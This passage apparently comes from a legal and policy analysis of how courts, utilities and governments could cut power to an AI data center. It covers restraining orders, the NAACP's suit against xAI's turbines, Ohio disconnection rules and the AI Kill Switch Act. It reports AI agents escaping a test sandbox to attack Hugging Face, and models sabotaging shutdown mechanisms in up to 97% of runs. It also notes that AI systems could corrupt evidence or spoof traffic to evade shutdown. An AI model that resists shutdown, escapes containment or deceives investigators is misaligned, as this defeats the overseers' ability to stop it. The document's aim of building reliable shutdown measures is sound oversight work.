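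Private citizens can also enforce nearly every major federal environmental statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. Under the Clean Air Act, a citizen can sue a company that exceeds emission limits or violates permit requirements. For emission violations, the citizen must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is far too long for an emergency.

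Data centers had faced few such lawsuits by December 2025, when *Litigators build toolkit to fight AI data centers* (Farah, 2025) reported that most opposition was still outside court. Opponents were considering claims about endangered species, water and the powers of state regulators, none of which depend on what a data center's computers are doing.

### Restraining orders without notice

The fastest court order is a temporary restraining order. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(b) lets a judge issue one before the other side knows about the request. The plaintiff must swear to specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it.

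Judges are reluctant to cut off a site's power. Baker McKenzie's *TRO Denied in Second BitConnect Lawsuit* (2018) reports that a federal judge in Florida refused to freeze the assets of BitConnect, a cryptocurrency company, although the plaintiffs warned the money might disappear. The judge called an order without notice "an extraordinary remedy". A Kentucky court had already issued a restraining order against BitConnect, so the result can depend on the judge and the evidence.

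A restraining order issued without notice lasts for up to 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. If a federal judge used such an order to shut down a data center on Monday, March 1, 2027, it would expire by March 15, or by March 29 with a good-cause extension. The data center could ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allowed, so a hearing might take place by Wednesday.

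A judge can also decide that the request is not urgent enough. In *xAI TRO Order* (2026), signed on July 31 in a Minnesota federal case unrelated to electricity, the judge turned an emergency motion into a request for a preliminary injunction and set a hearing for August 19. The order cited a precedent in which a plaintiff's delay counted against an injunction, so someone who has known about a danger for months will have trouble justifying an emergency request.

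### The preliminary injunction

A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case, which may take years. The court can issue one only after notifying the other side, and it normally holds a hearing. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the plaintiff must show that:

- it is likely to win the case,
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction,
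- the balance of hardships favors it,
- the injunction is in the public interest.

Environmental groups sued over the Navy's sonar training off Southern California, which they said harmed whales, and a lower court restricted the training. The Supreme Court removed the restrictions the Navy challenged, holding that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough to justify them. It also concluded that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to whales, even if that harm was likely. The justices relied heavily on sworn statements from senior officers.

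In a data center case, the second factor would favor a plaintiff worried about deaths or lung disease, because money cannot undo them. The operator would cite the cost of idle servers and the harm to its customers under the third factor. A plaintiff other than the federal government may also have to post security to cover the operator's losses if the court later finds the injunction was wrongly issued. A neighborhood group could not cover the losses of a large data center, but judges in environmental cases sometimes require only a token amount or none.

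The operator can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, but it must obey the injunction during the appeal, even if it is sure that the judge got the law wrong, unless a court grants a stay, which puts the injunction on hold. A court deciding whether to grant a stay considers much the same factors as in *Winter*, starting with whether the appeal is likely to succeed. An appeals court can act on an emergency request within days, so a shutdown ordered by a trial judge may last less than a week.

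### Ordering the operator to stop

Most of these lawsuits seek an order requiring the operator to stop doing something. An order to shut down the servers applies whether their electricity comes from the grid or from generators on the site, but the operator's own staff have to carry it out. An order requiring the utility to disconnect the site avoids that problem, but it covers only the power that the utility supplies.

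The order against the utility is harder to get, because the utility has usually done nothing wrong and the plaintiff has no claim against it. Under Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, and only if they have actual notice of the order.

A utility that keeps supplying a customer under its tariff has a good argument that it is not in active concert with anyone, since the law requires it to serve. That argument would be weaker if the utility learned of the injunction and then built a new line to help the customer get around it. The rule also matters for leased data centers such as TeraWulf's in Kentucky. If an injunction named only the landlord, the parties might dispute whether it bound the tenant, Anthropic, so a careful plaintiff would sue both.

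The injunction could still help a utility that wanted to disconnect the site. If the utility relied on a rule like Ohio's, which permits disconnection for illegal service, a judge's finding that the operation was illegal would be much better evidence than a letter from the police.

### Enlisting the utility under the All Writs Act

A federal court can sometimes give orders to a company that is not a party to the case. The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* The FBI was investigating illegal gambling, and a judge had authorized it to monitor two telephones with pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialed. The judge also ordered the phone company to help. The company provided some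 information but refused to lease the FBI the lines it needed to install the devices discreetly.

The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. It held that a court's power can extend to outsiders who "are in a position to frustrate the implementation of a court order", even if they have done nothing wrong, but that the court may not impose an unreasonable burden on them. Several facts counted against the phone company. It was a heavily regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, it used pen registers itself, and the job took little effort. The order also required the FBI to pay it, and the FBI had no other practical way to do the surveillance.

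An electric utility is like the phone company in most of these respects. It routinely disconnects customers, and opening a few breakers would take little effort. If a site's operator defied an order to shut down, a federal judge could plausibly order the utility to cut the site's power.

The utility would have two arguments that New York Telephone lacked. First, disconnecting a very large customer might cost the utility millions of dollars a month in revenue, whereas New York Telephone was getting paid. The judge could address this by making the operator keep paying its minimum charges. Second, the court might have another way to enforce its order, such as sending US marshals to the building. The strength of that argument would depend on whether marshals could safely shut down a building full of equipment they did not understand.

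The Act applies only to federal courts and helps them carry out orders in cases they already have the power to decide. It does not give anyone a new reason to sue, and a judge cannot use it to get around a statute that specifically covers the situation. A state judge would have to rely on state law, although many state courts have broad powers to enforce their own orders.

### A restraining order against a bitcoin mine

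Niagara Falls, New York, used both its own authority and a court's to close cryptocurrency mines in 2022. The city's moratorium on mining ended on September 30. Four days later, the mining company Bit Digital received notice that the city had ordered a shutdown at Blockfusion, citing zoning violations. Blockfusion hosted 17% of Bit Digital's machines, according to *Blockfusion's Crypto Mine in Niagara Falls Shut Down Due to Zoning Ordinances* (2022). The city did not need a judge to issue that order, but it might have needed one if Blockfusion had ignored it.

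The city sued U.S. Bitcoin, a mining company, in the state Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court. It claimed the company's mine on Buffalo Avenue was a public nuisance and violated the zoning code. It asked for a preliminary injunction closing three mines in the city until they complied with new zoning rules.

On December 1, 2022, Justice Sedita issued a temporary restraining order that required U.S. Bitcoin to stop "any and all forms of cryptocurrency mining" until a hearing on the injunction, according to the Lockport Union-Sun & Journal (2023). The order was addressed to the mining company, and the quoted wording did not require the local utility to cut power to the site.

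On December 8, the city went back to court to seek a daily fine against U.S. Bitcoin for allegedly still mining, according to *Niagara Falls Seeks Contempt Order And Fines For Cryptomining Operator* (2023), a badly garbled repost of a local news story. The request was still pending on January 23, more than seven weeks after the restraining order. A federal restraining order issued without notice normally expires within 14 days, but New York's rules set no such limit. Another judge, Justice Pace, later ruled against the company, and its lawyer said he would appeal.

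The city asked the court to hold U.S. Bitcoin in contempt, the usual penalty for disobeying a court order. In civil contempt, a judge typically imposes a fine that grows until the company complies. A daily fine may not work if the business earns more by staying open. A mine that made $50,000 a day could afford a $10,000 daily fine for quite a while. The judge could then raise the fine or jail the executives responsible.

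Under Rule 70, if a party fails to do a specific act that a judgment requires, a federal court can also appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. A plaintiff could ask the judge to appoint an engineer, or perhaps the utility itself, to shut down the site.

### The NAACP's lawsuit against xAI

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and its Mississippi branch have asked a federal court in Mississippi to shut down the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus 2 supercomputer, a large AI data center. The court has spent much of 2026 on the request. The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center. An xAI subsidiary built them, so an order would go to the company, and no utility would have to disconnect anything.

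The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how quickly the plant went up. On July 25, 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental agency about its plans. Four days later, the agency replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit because they would sit on trailers and stay for less than a year. By December the plant had 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The NAACP argues that nothing about the plant is mobile. Each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to its filing as reported in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

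The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14. It asked for civil penalties of $124,426 per day of violation and an order stopping the turbines until xAI had permits for them. At that rate, a full year of violations would cost about $45 million. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in its Southaven operation, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, so an injunction would threaten it much more than the fines.

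On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction. The court held a conference a week later and gave xAI and the federal government until June 15 to respond. It then scheduled a hearing on the evidence for August 24, 110 days after the request.

On June 15, the company asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Mississippi's rules exempted the turbines as "mobile sources" and that an abrupt loss of power would largely disable its chatbot, Grok, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026).

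The Justice Department also filed a motion that day, asking to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then end it. Under the Clean Air Act, the government can block a citizen's suit by bringing and diligently pursuing its own. Coleman (2026) points out in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* that neither the EPA nor Mississippi had sued xAI, so the department needed a broader theory. It argued that its right to join the case included the right to dismiss it, because enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job.

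The department compared this to a 2023 Supreme Court case about the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue companies that defraud the government. Coleman thought the comparison was weak. The False Claims Act expressly allows the government to dismiss a whistleblower's case over their objection, but the Clean Air Act has no such wording. Clean Air Act plaintiffs, unlike whistleblowers, also have to show that they were harmed themselves.

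Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the government's motion by early September, when the administration demanded that she either let it join or pause the case, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP*. On September 18, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. The appeals court declined to pause the case and noted that she had not yet ruled on the motion.

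Brown ruled on October 19. She let the government join the case but held that it could not end the lawsuit on its own and that its appeal had been premature (The Dispute Index, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, 2026). She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

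On October 30, she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air pollution plan, that the NAACP was entitled to sue, and that citizen suits were constitutional, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The opinion rejected xAI's main defense, which should help the NAACP show that it is likely to win, but it was not a final decision that xAI had broken the law.

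The NAACP's request for an injunction was still undecided at that point, 177 days after it was made. The government has since asked Brown for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the case, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026). It needs permission because a party can normally appeal such a ruling only after the case ends. If the courts allow the appeal and pause the case, the turbines could run for many more months.

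xAI kept expanding the plant while the court considered all this. The NAACP counted 33 turbines on the day it sued, and Mississippi Today put the number at 69 in October. The state has let some of them run for five months beyond the original 12-month limit because the permanent turbines are late. In August, the company said that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted power plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. If that happens before Brown rules, there may be nothing left for an injunction to stop.

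A court would probably move faster if people were in immediate danger. Air pollution harms people gradually, and the NAACP itself waited three weeks after suing to ask for a preliminary injunction. Still, the case suggests that a lawsuit may not shut down an AI data center quickly when the operator and the federal government both want it to stay on.

### National security and the public interest

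The government's security argument relies on a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Department of War's chief digital and AI officer. According to the Justice Department's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He described Grok as one of only three advanced models suitable for critical missions on classified networks and credited it with helping US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran.

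Brown wrote in her October 19 order that the court "does not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant", according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. She wrote this when deciding whether the Clean Air Act lets the government dismiss a citizen's lawsuit, and the Justice Department had told her that its reasons should not affect the answer. The injunction is a different question because *Winter* requires her to consider the public interest, which includes national security.

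The Supreme Court's decisions give xAI some help on that question. In *Winter*, the justices accepted the Navy's account of what it needed. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without a water pollution permit. The Court held that a judge could order the Navy to apply for a permit and let the training continue while it did so. Brown could similarly decide that xAI needs permits but let it run the turbines while it gets them.

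The NAACP answers that Congress has already decided what the public interest requires. In its brief, it quotes an appeals court as saying that judges must respect the public interest a statute protects, which here is clean air. xAI is also a private company whose computers do much more than military work. Stanley's statement is about a government version of Grok, and Brown could ask how much of Colossus 2's power that version needs.

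She could then order a partial shutdown. If the military's work needed 50 MW, for example, she could let xAI generate that much and order the rest shut down in stages. The NAACP also claims in its brief that only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines then on site had proper pollution controls, so she could order the other 19 shut down first.

According to Stanley's statement, four advanced commercial models can support national security work, so the owners of the other three could make the same argument as xAI and ask the government to defend their power supplies. But judges' deference to the military could also help someone trying to shut a data center down. If defense officials swore that a system inside was a threat to the country, the operator would have a hard time persuading a judge that the public interest required keeping it on.

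### Emergency orders under section 303

The EPA has a much faster power than the one the NAACP is using. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act applies when the agency has evidence that a source of pollution presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. The EPA can then ask a federal court to order the emissions stopped, without giving 60 days' notice. It does not have to prove that the polluter broke any other rule, so even a plant with all its permits could be forced to shut down.

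If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, the EPA's administrator can issue an order without a judge. The agency must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

The agency used this power on May 14, 2021, when it ordered the Limetree Bay oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands to pause operations for up to 60 days. The order followed a series of accidents that included a release of oil droplets over nearby homes. The Justice Department sued on July 12, one day before the 60 days ended.

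Section 303 could therefore stop a plant like xAI's within a day, if the EPA had good evidence that its emissions were an immediate danger. That would be harder to show for turbines that raise the risk of disease over years than for a refinery raining oil on houses. The larger obstacle is that only the EPA can use the section, and the federal government supports xAI. States must have comparable emergency powers in their own air pollution plans, but Mississippi has also opposed the NAACP's lawsuit.

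The section covers pollution, so it would not justify an order against a data center just because its AI system was dangerous. If a site took all its electricity from the grid, the EPA would have few grounds to act until the site started its diesel generators.

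## Which routes would reach a data center running a dangerous AI system, and how soon

A data center could run a dangerous AI system without causing the pollution, battery fire or unpaid bills that would let the EPA, a fire official or its utility act. Suppose a 300 MW site in Ohio gets its power from an investor-owned utility, pays its bills on time and has sound wiring. Federal investigators tell the utility that an AI system on the site's servers is attacking hospitals' computers, and that they want the power shut off.

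### Looking for an ordinary fault

Several routes fail immediately. The utility cannot cite nonpayment because the operator owes nothing. A building official's emergency power covers the building and its equipment, which are safe. The rules for power shortages apply only if the grid is short of power that day.

Disconnection for a breach of the tariff is more promising, because a site this big must meet many conditions. For example, the utility might discover that the operator had added load without its consent. If the utility mailed a notice that Tuesday, it could disconnect the site on Sunday. But the operator could fix the breach by Thursday and keep its power.

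AEP Ohio's ban on load swings that upset the grid would not help for long either, because the operator could steady its demand and keep running the same computation.

If a utility searched for a breach because officials had asked it to, it would also risk a lawsuit, since the operator would call the breach a pretext.

### Does an AI attack count as an "emergency" in Ohio?

The best ground for the utility is probably ground L in Ohio's rule, which allows a cutoff without notice when an emergency may threaten people, the area or the electrical system. A lawyer for the utility could argue as follows:

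1. An attack that is disabling hospitals is an emergency in the ordinary sense of the word.
2. It may threaten people's health or safety. The words "may threaten" mean that the utility does not have to wait for a patient to die.
3. The rule lists people separately from the area and the electrical system, so a threat to patients is enough, even if they are in another state and the grid is fine.
4. The rule does not require the emergency to come from the customer's wiring. Other grounds already deal with harmful equipment and safety hazards.
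5. The site's electricity keeps the attack going, so cutting it off would reduce the threat.

If all of this is right, the utility can open the breakers on Tuesday.

The operator's lawyers would argue that the other grounds on Ohio's list narrow the meaning of "emergency". Courts often interpret a broad word in light of the words around it, and most of the other grounds concern the customer's account, its equipment or the utility's property. A judge could decide that "emergency" means something like a flood or a fire next door, where live wires would make matters worse. Ground L would still cover something the hazard ground does not, namely dangers that start outside the customer's wiring.

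The utility also lacks evidence of its own, since it cannot see what the servers are doing. The rule lets it act on a possible threat, but the emergency itself presumably has to be real. If the investigators have the wrong building, the utility has disconnected a customer that was doing nothing unusual. It would be in a much better position with a signed statement from the investigators and network records linking the attack to the site.

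The utility's duty to serve also weighs against reading "emergency" to cover anything a customer's computers might do to strangers. Under that reading, a utility could cut off a social network during a riot, or a newspaper's servers the night before an election. A court would be reluctant to let a monopoly make those choices under a rule about electric service.

The argument would be weaker under the narrower hazard rules in Oregon and Texas. Oklahoma's wording is closer to Ohio's, and New Hampshire's "clear and present danger to life" may be the easiest to apply to an attack on hospitals.

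The Ohio argument is plausible if the attack is under way and officials can prove where it is coming from. It is weak if the AI system has only failed a safety test, because a worrying test result is hard to call an emergency.

### When the operator asks, and when it refuses

The utility needs none of these arguments if the operator wants the power off. Ohio allows a utility to disconnect a customer without notice when the customer requests it. The operator can also shut down the servers itself, which is usually quicker and puts less strain on the equipment. It might still ask the utility to cut the power if it no longer trusted its own control software, but its staff would also have to keep the backup generators off.

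The utility has to verify who is requesting the disconnection. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article on how the law can halt AI systems, describes an AI agent that shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A dispatcher would make the same mistake by cutting off a 300 MW data center for anyone who sounded like the site's manager. The service agreement could prevent this by naming the people who may request disconnection and giving a number for the utility to call back.

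The utility's customer may not be the company that runs the AI system. If Anthropic wanted the utility to cut the power at TeraWulf's site in Kentucky, it would probably have to go through its landlord.

An operator that refuses to shut down is much harder to deal with. It may think the investigators are wrong, fear losing its customers, or be behind the attack itself. It may also have the federal government on its side, as xAI does in Mississippi. Someone else then needs legal grounds to cut off its power, and the operator's lawyers will contest the cutoff the same day.

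A hospital could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which lets victims ask for an injunction. The operator would reply that the law covers intentional access and that it never meant to attack anyone. That defense would be weaker if the operator learned of the attack and kept the servers running.

### How long each route takes

The table compares the routes. Its estimates assume that officials already know which site to cut off, that a judge is available when the route needs one, and that the utility can operate the breakers remotely.

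| Route | Trigger | Who decides | Proof needed | Shortest realistic time to an open breaker | How the customer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | The operator wants the power off | The operator | The caller's identity and authority | Under an hour (estimate) | Ask for the power back |
| Ohio's emergency ground | An emergency may threaten people | The utility | Evidence linking the site to the attack | 2 to 24 hours (estimate) | Show that the emergency is over, or get an order from the commission or a court |
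| Physical hazard | Dangerous equipment or a fire | The utility or a building official | Signs of the hazard | Minutes to hours (estimate), but this site has no hazard | Repair the fault |
| Power shortage | The grid cannot meet demand | The grid operator | Its own measurements | About 15 minutes under PJM's target, but only in a shortage | Wait for the shortage to end |
| Tariff breach | The customer breaks a condition | The utility | The breach | Five days after the postmark | Fix the breach |
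| Nonpayment | A bill is overdue | The utility | The unpaid bill | Four weeks after the bill goes out, but this site has paid | Pay |
| Police evidence and a judge's finding | Illegal use that endangers the public | A judge | Probable cause | 1 to 4 days (estimate), if a state extended California's telephone rule to electricity | Challenge the police at a prompt hearing |
| Temporary restraining order | Immediate and irreparable harm | A judge | Sworn facts and a valid legal claim | 1 to 3 days if the operator obeys, a week or more if the court has to enlist the utility (estimates) | Ask the judge to lift it, on two days' notice in federal court |
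| Preliminary injunction | Irreparable harm before trial | A judge | A likely win, plus the other *Winter* factors | Several weeks (estimate) | Appeal and ask for a stay |

Most of this time is spent persuading somebody with authority to act, and then persuading the utility that it will not have to pay for a mistake. Opening the breakers takes very little time, though the utility might also want a few minutes to coordinate with the grid operator, because losing 300 MW of demand without warning can disturb the grid.

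The fastest routes are available only if the operator agrees or the site has some other problem. Otherwise, the remaining routes are the emergency ground, which a court might reject, and a restraining order, which has a firmer legal basis but would normally bind the operator rather than the utility. Officials would be sensible to try both at once, because a restraining order would also strengthen the utility's case for disconnecting the site.

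### A week without a known site

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a test of whether officials would know which site to disconnect. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and got out onto the internet, and 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems.

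The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing who was responsible and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, a week after it ended, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

During that week, even a utility that could disconnect any data center within a minute would not have known which one to disconnect. If officials had correctly guessed that OpenAI was responsible, they would still have had to find out which buildings the agents were running in, most likely by asking the company. The times in the table should therefore be counted from when investigators identify the site, which may be long after the attack begins.

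Cutting the power might still have been useful if the agents had kept attacking after July 20 and OpenAI had been unable to stop them. OpenAI moved to contain them itself, so the incident did not show how a utility would respond.

### Ninety minutes without touching the power

A month earlier, a federal order had taken two AI models out of use much faster. Perez recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take down Fable.

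Of the routes in the table that would work on a healthy site, only the customer's own request is as fast as the order. The order was also more precise than a power cut, since Anthropic could keep running its other models on the same servers. Anthropic restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after the company had trained a filter against the weakness that worried the government.

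The order worked quickly because Anthropic obeyed it, even though the company disputed the reasons for it. The government never published the directive or explained its legal basis. An order about who may use a model would also be a poor fit for the Ohio case, where the AI system is attacking hospitals and suspending its users might not stop it. If the Ohio operator refused to comply, the government would soon be in court.

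### Perez's six places to stop an AI agent

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, lists six points at which someone could halt an AI agent:

- the model itself,
- its connections to tools and other services,
- the server that runs the agent's program,
- the servers that run the model,
- the chips,
- the power supply.

Different companies may control different parts of an AI system, and stopping one part may leave the others running. In the Ohio case, the model might run at the 300 MW site while the program that sends it instructions runs on a cloud server in Virginia. Cutting the power in Ohio would stop the model there, but the program could connect to another copy of the model.

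A power cut also cannot undo what the agent has already done. Malicious software it had planted in a hospital would still be there, and the cut might corrupt the logs that investigators need. But a breaker's big advantage over the other controls is that it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. He concludes that a shutdown has to rely on controls the agent cannot alter.

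His survey covers forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, are aimed at a system in operation. None covers the power supply.

South Korea's law comes closest to what the Ohio investigators need. The head of a central government agency can require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient of the request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But these requests go to the people who develop, provide and use the technology, so a utility could argue that the law doesn't cover it.

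Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. For AI agents, what was missing was usually a technical way to stop them rather than the legal authority to do so. The figures are rough because the reports come from a public database and two language models classified them. Disconnecting a data center would present the opposite problem, since breakers can cut its power but the legal authority to use them is missing.

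He proposes an emergency law to supply that authority. The agency that oversees an AI system could order the companies that control its infrastructure to interrupt specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other users, set conditions for resuming service, and expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it. He names compute providers, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to their tools, but not utilities, so a legislature that wanted to include utilities would be wise to name them in the law.

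### The AI Kill Switch Act

A narrower bill in Congress would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and an AI system causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer did not intend.

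The bill would not let the secretary give orders to a utility. It covers companies that operate an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A utility does none of this, and neither does a landlord that only rents out a building. The bill never mentions electricity. The secretary could update the definition of a covered company by rule, but a court might well object if the update included electric utilities.

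If the Ohio operator met the definition, the secretary could order it to shut down that Tuesday. The operator would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If it refused, it could face a fine of up to $20 million a day after notice and a hearing. A company earning the minimum $500 million a year from the technology makes about $1.4 million a day from it, so the maximum fine would far exceed those daily earnings. But the fine would not cut off the data center's electricity. To do that, the government would have to ask a court to enforce the order, and the court might then need the utility's help.

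The bill also excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply. The government could have replied that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI traced the attack, so its drafters could not have had that dispute in mind.

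Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of its term. The bill was then still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and if it does not pass in time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory kill switches but expects divided government to make the timing of any law uncertain.

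Another bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, would help federal agencies monitor AI agents on their own networks and shut them off if necessary, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It would not reach a private data center.

California came closer to regulating data centers in 2024, when its legislature passed S.B. 1047. The bill would have required AI developers and some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down their systems, but the governor vetoed it.

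### Writing the power into the connection terms

Local governments could act without waiting for Congress. AI Now Institute's *Retain the Right to Curb or Shut Down Energy During Citywide Emergencies* recommends that cities approving a data center's energy supply add a binding clause that lets them reduce the supply or temporarily shut it off in an emergency. The clause is meant to keep power flowing to residents during, for example, a heat wave. A city could extend it to cover an attack by an AI system, although it might need the agreement of the utility or the state commission.

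Utilities can also set terms that depend on what a customer computes. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, has a separate rate for blockchain computing and can make those customers cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice. It does this for reasons of power supply rather than safety, but an American commission could approve a similar category for large AI systems, with a duty to disclose who runs them and a ground for disconnecting them.

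Disclosure would also help with the problem in the Hugging Face case. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out that authorities have to know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They judge that data center inspections face no technological hurdles. PJM's new registry will record where large customers are, but investigators would also need to know whose AI systems each site runs.

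*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reserves power shutdowns for the worst cases. Its scale of responses to a hostile AI system starts with monitoring and isolating the system, moves on to shutting down networks and denying it computing power, and ends with shutting down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. Gruetzemacher has in mind outages so wide that they could endanger people on life support. Disconnecting a single data center would do far less harm and fits better in the middle of the scale. He also warns against lifting such measures before someone has dealt with the AI system, because the system could start again. Ohio's rules do not provide for such a delay, since the utility must reconnect a customer promptly once the cause of the cutoff is gone.

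### The case against a shutdown power

Officials will sometimes be wrong. Suppose they receive 20 reports of a dangerous AI system in a year, and only one is true. If their checks confirm the true report but also 10% of the false ones, they will order about three shutdowns, and about two will be mistakes. Each mistaken shutdown could take hundreds of innocent companies offline, possibly including a hospital, and patients could be hurt.

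Someone could also deceive the officials on purpose. A competitor might fake evidence of an attack, or an AI system might route its traffic so that another company's data center appeared to be responsible. Perez warns that AI systems can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop them. A fast channel for shutdown orders would be a target for hackers, who could use it to disconnect several large sites at once and destabilize the grid.

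A president or governor could also deliberately abuse the authority to disconnect customers, by threatening to cut off electricity to an AI company that had criticized him or by leaving a friendly company alone. The federal government has already made an AI company withdraw two models without publishing its legal basis, and has gone to court to keep another company's turbines running. Neither action was necessarily improper, but they suggest how much discretion officials would have in choosing whom to disconnect.

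Barnett and colleagues favor building the capacity to halt dangerous AI, but they acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority. They argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require much more invasive measures. That is a good reason to prepare early, but it does not justify letting one official disconnect a site on suspicion.

Fear of a cutoff could also give operators another reason to build their own power plants. If they did, officials would lose whatever control the grid connection gave them.

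Time limits and quick reviews would reduce these risks without removing them. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the secretary five days to answer a request for reconsideration and treats silence as a refusal, so a company that received a mistaken order could be offline for most of a week before it got to court. The order would also have no expiry date. Perez's proposal is more careful because each order would lapse unless the agency showed again that the order was still necessary.

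A law could also require officials to first order the operator to stop, and let them turn to the utility only if the operator refused or failed to do so. Most operators would probably comply, as Anthropic did, so few sites would lose power. If a hostile operator might use the warning to move the AI system elsewhere, the law could let a judge waive the warning, as in *Goldin*.

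## What happens at a data center when the utility opens the breaker

If the utility in the Ohio case decides it has good legal grounds to cut off the 300 MW site, its managers tell the control room. A dispatcher there works out which breakers feed the site, warns the regional grid operator and, if there is time, telephones the data center. An instruction that starts with the grid operator passes through more organizations. In a notice about a Department of Energy emergency order, PJM explains that it works with the transmission owners, who work with the retail utilities, who coordinate with the data centers.

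The dispatcher then opens the breakers, all four of them on a ring like Dominion's. Opening them takes a fraction of a second. NERC's *Incident Review* describes a July 2024 line failure in which protective equipment cleared each of six short circuits within 66 milliseconds.

At most data centers the servers keep running because an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over instantly. The UPS is usually a bank of batteries with electronics that switch the load onto it. According to NERC, a centralized UPS typically carries 2 to 5 MW, so a 100 MW site would need at least 20. Other data centers put 3 to 4 kW units in the server racks. A third design uses a heavy flywheel, which keeps turning long enough to supply the load while a clutch starts a diesel engine.

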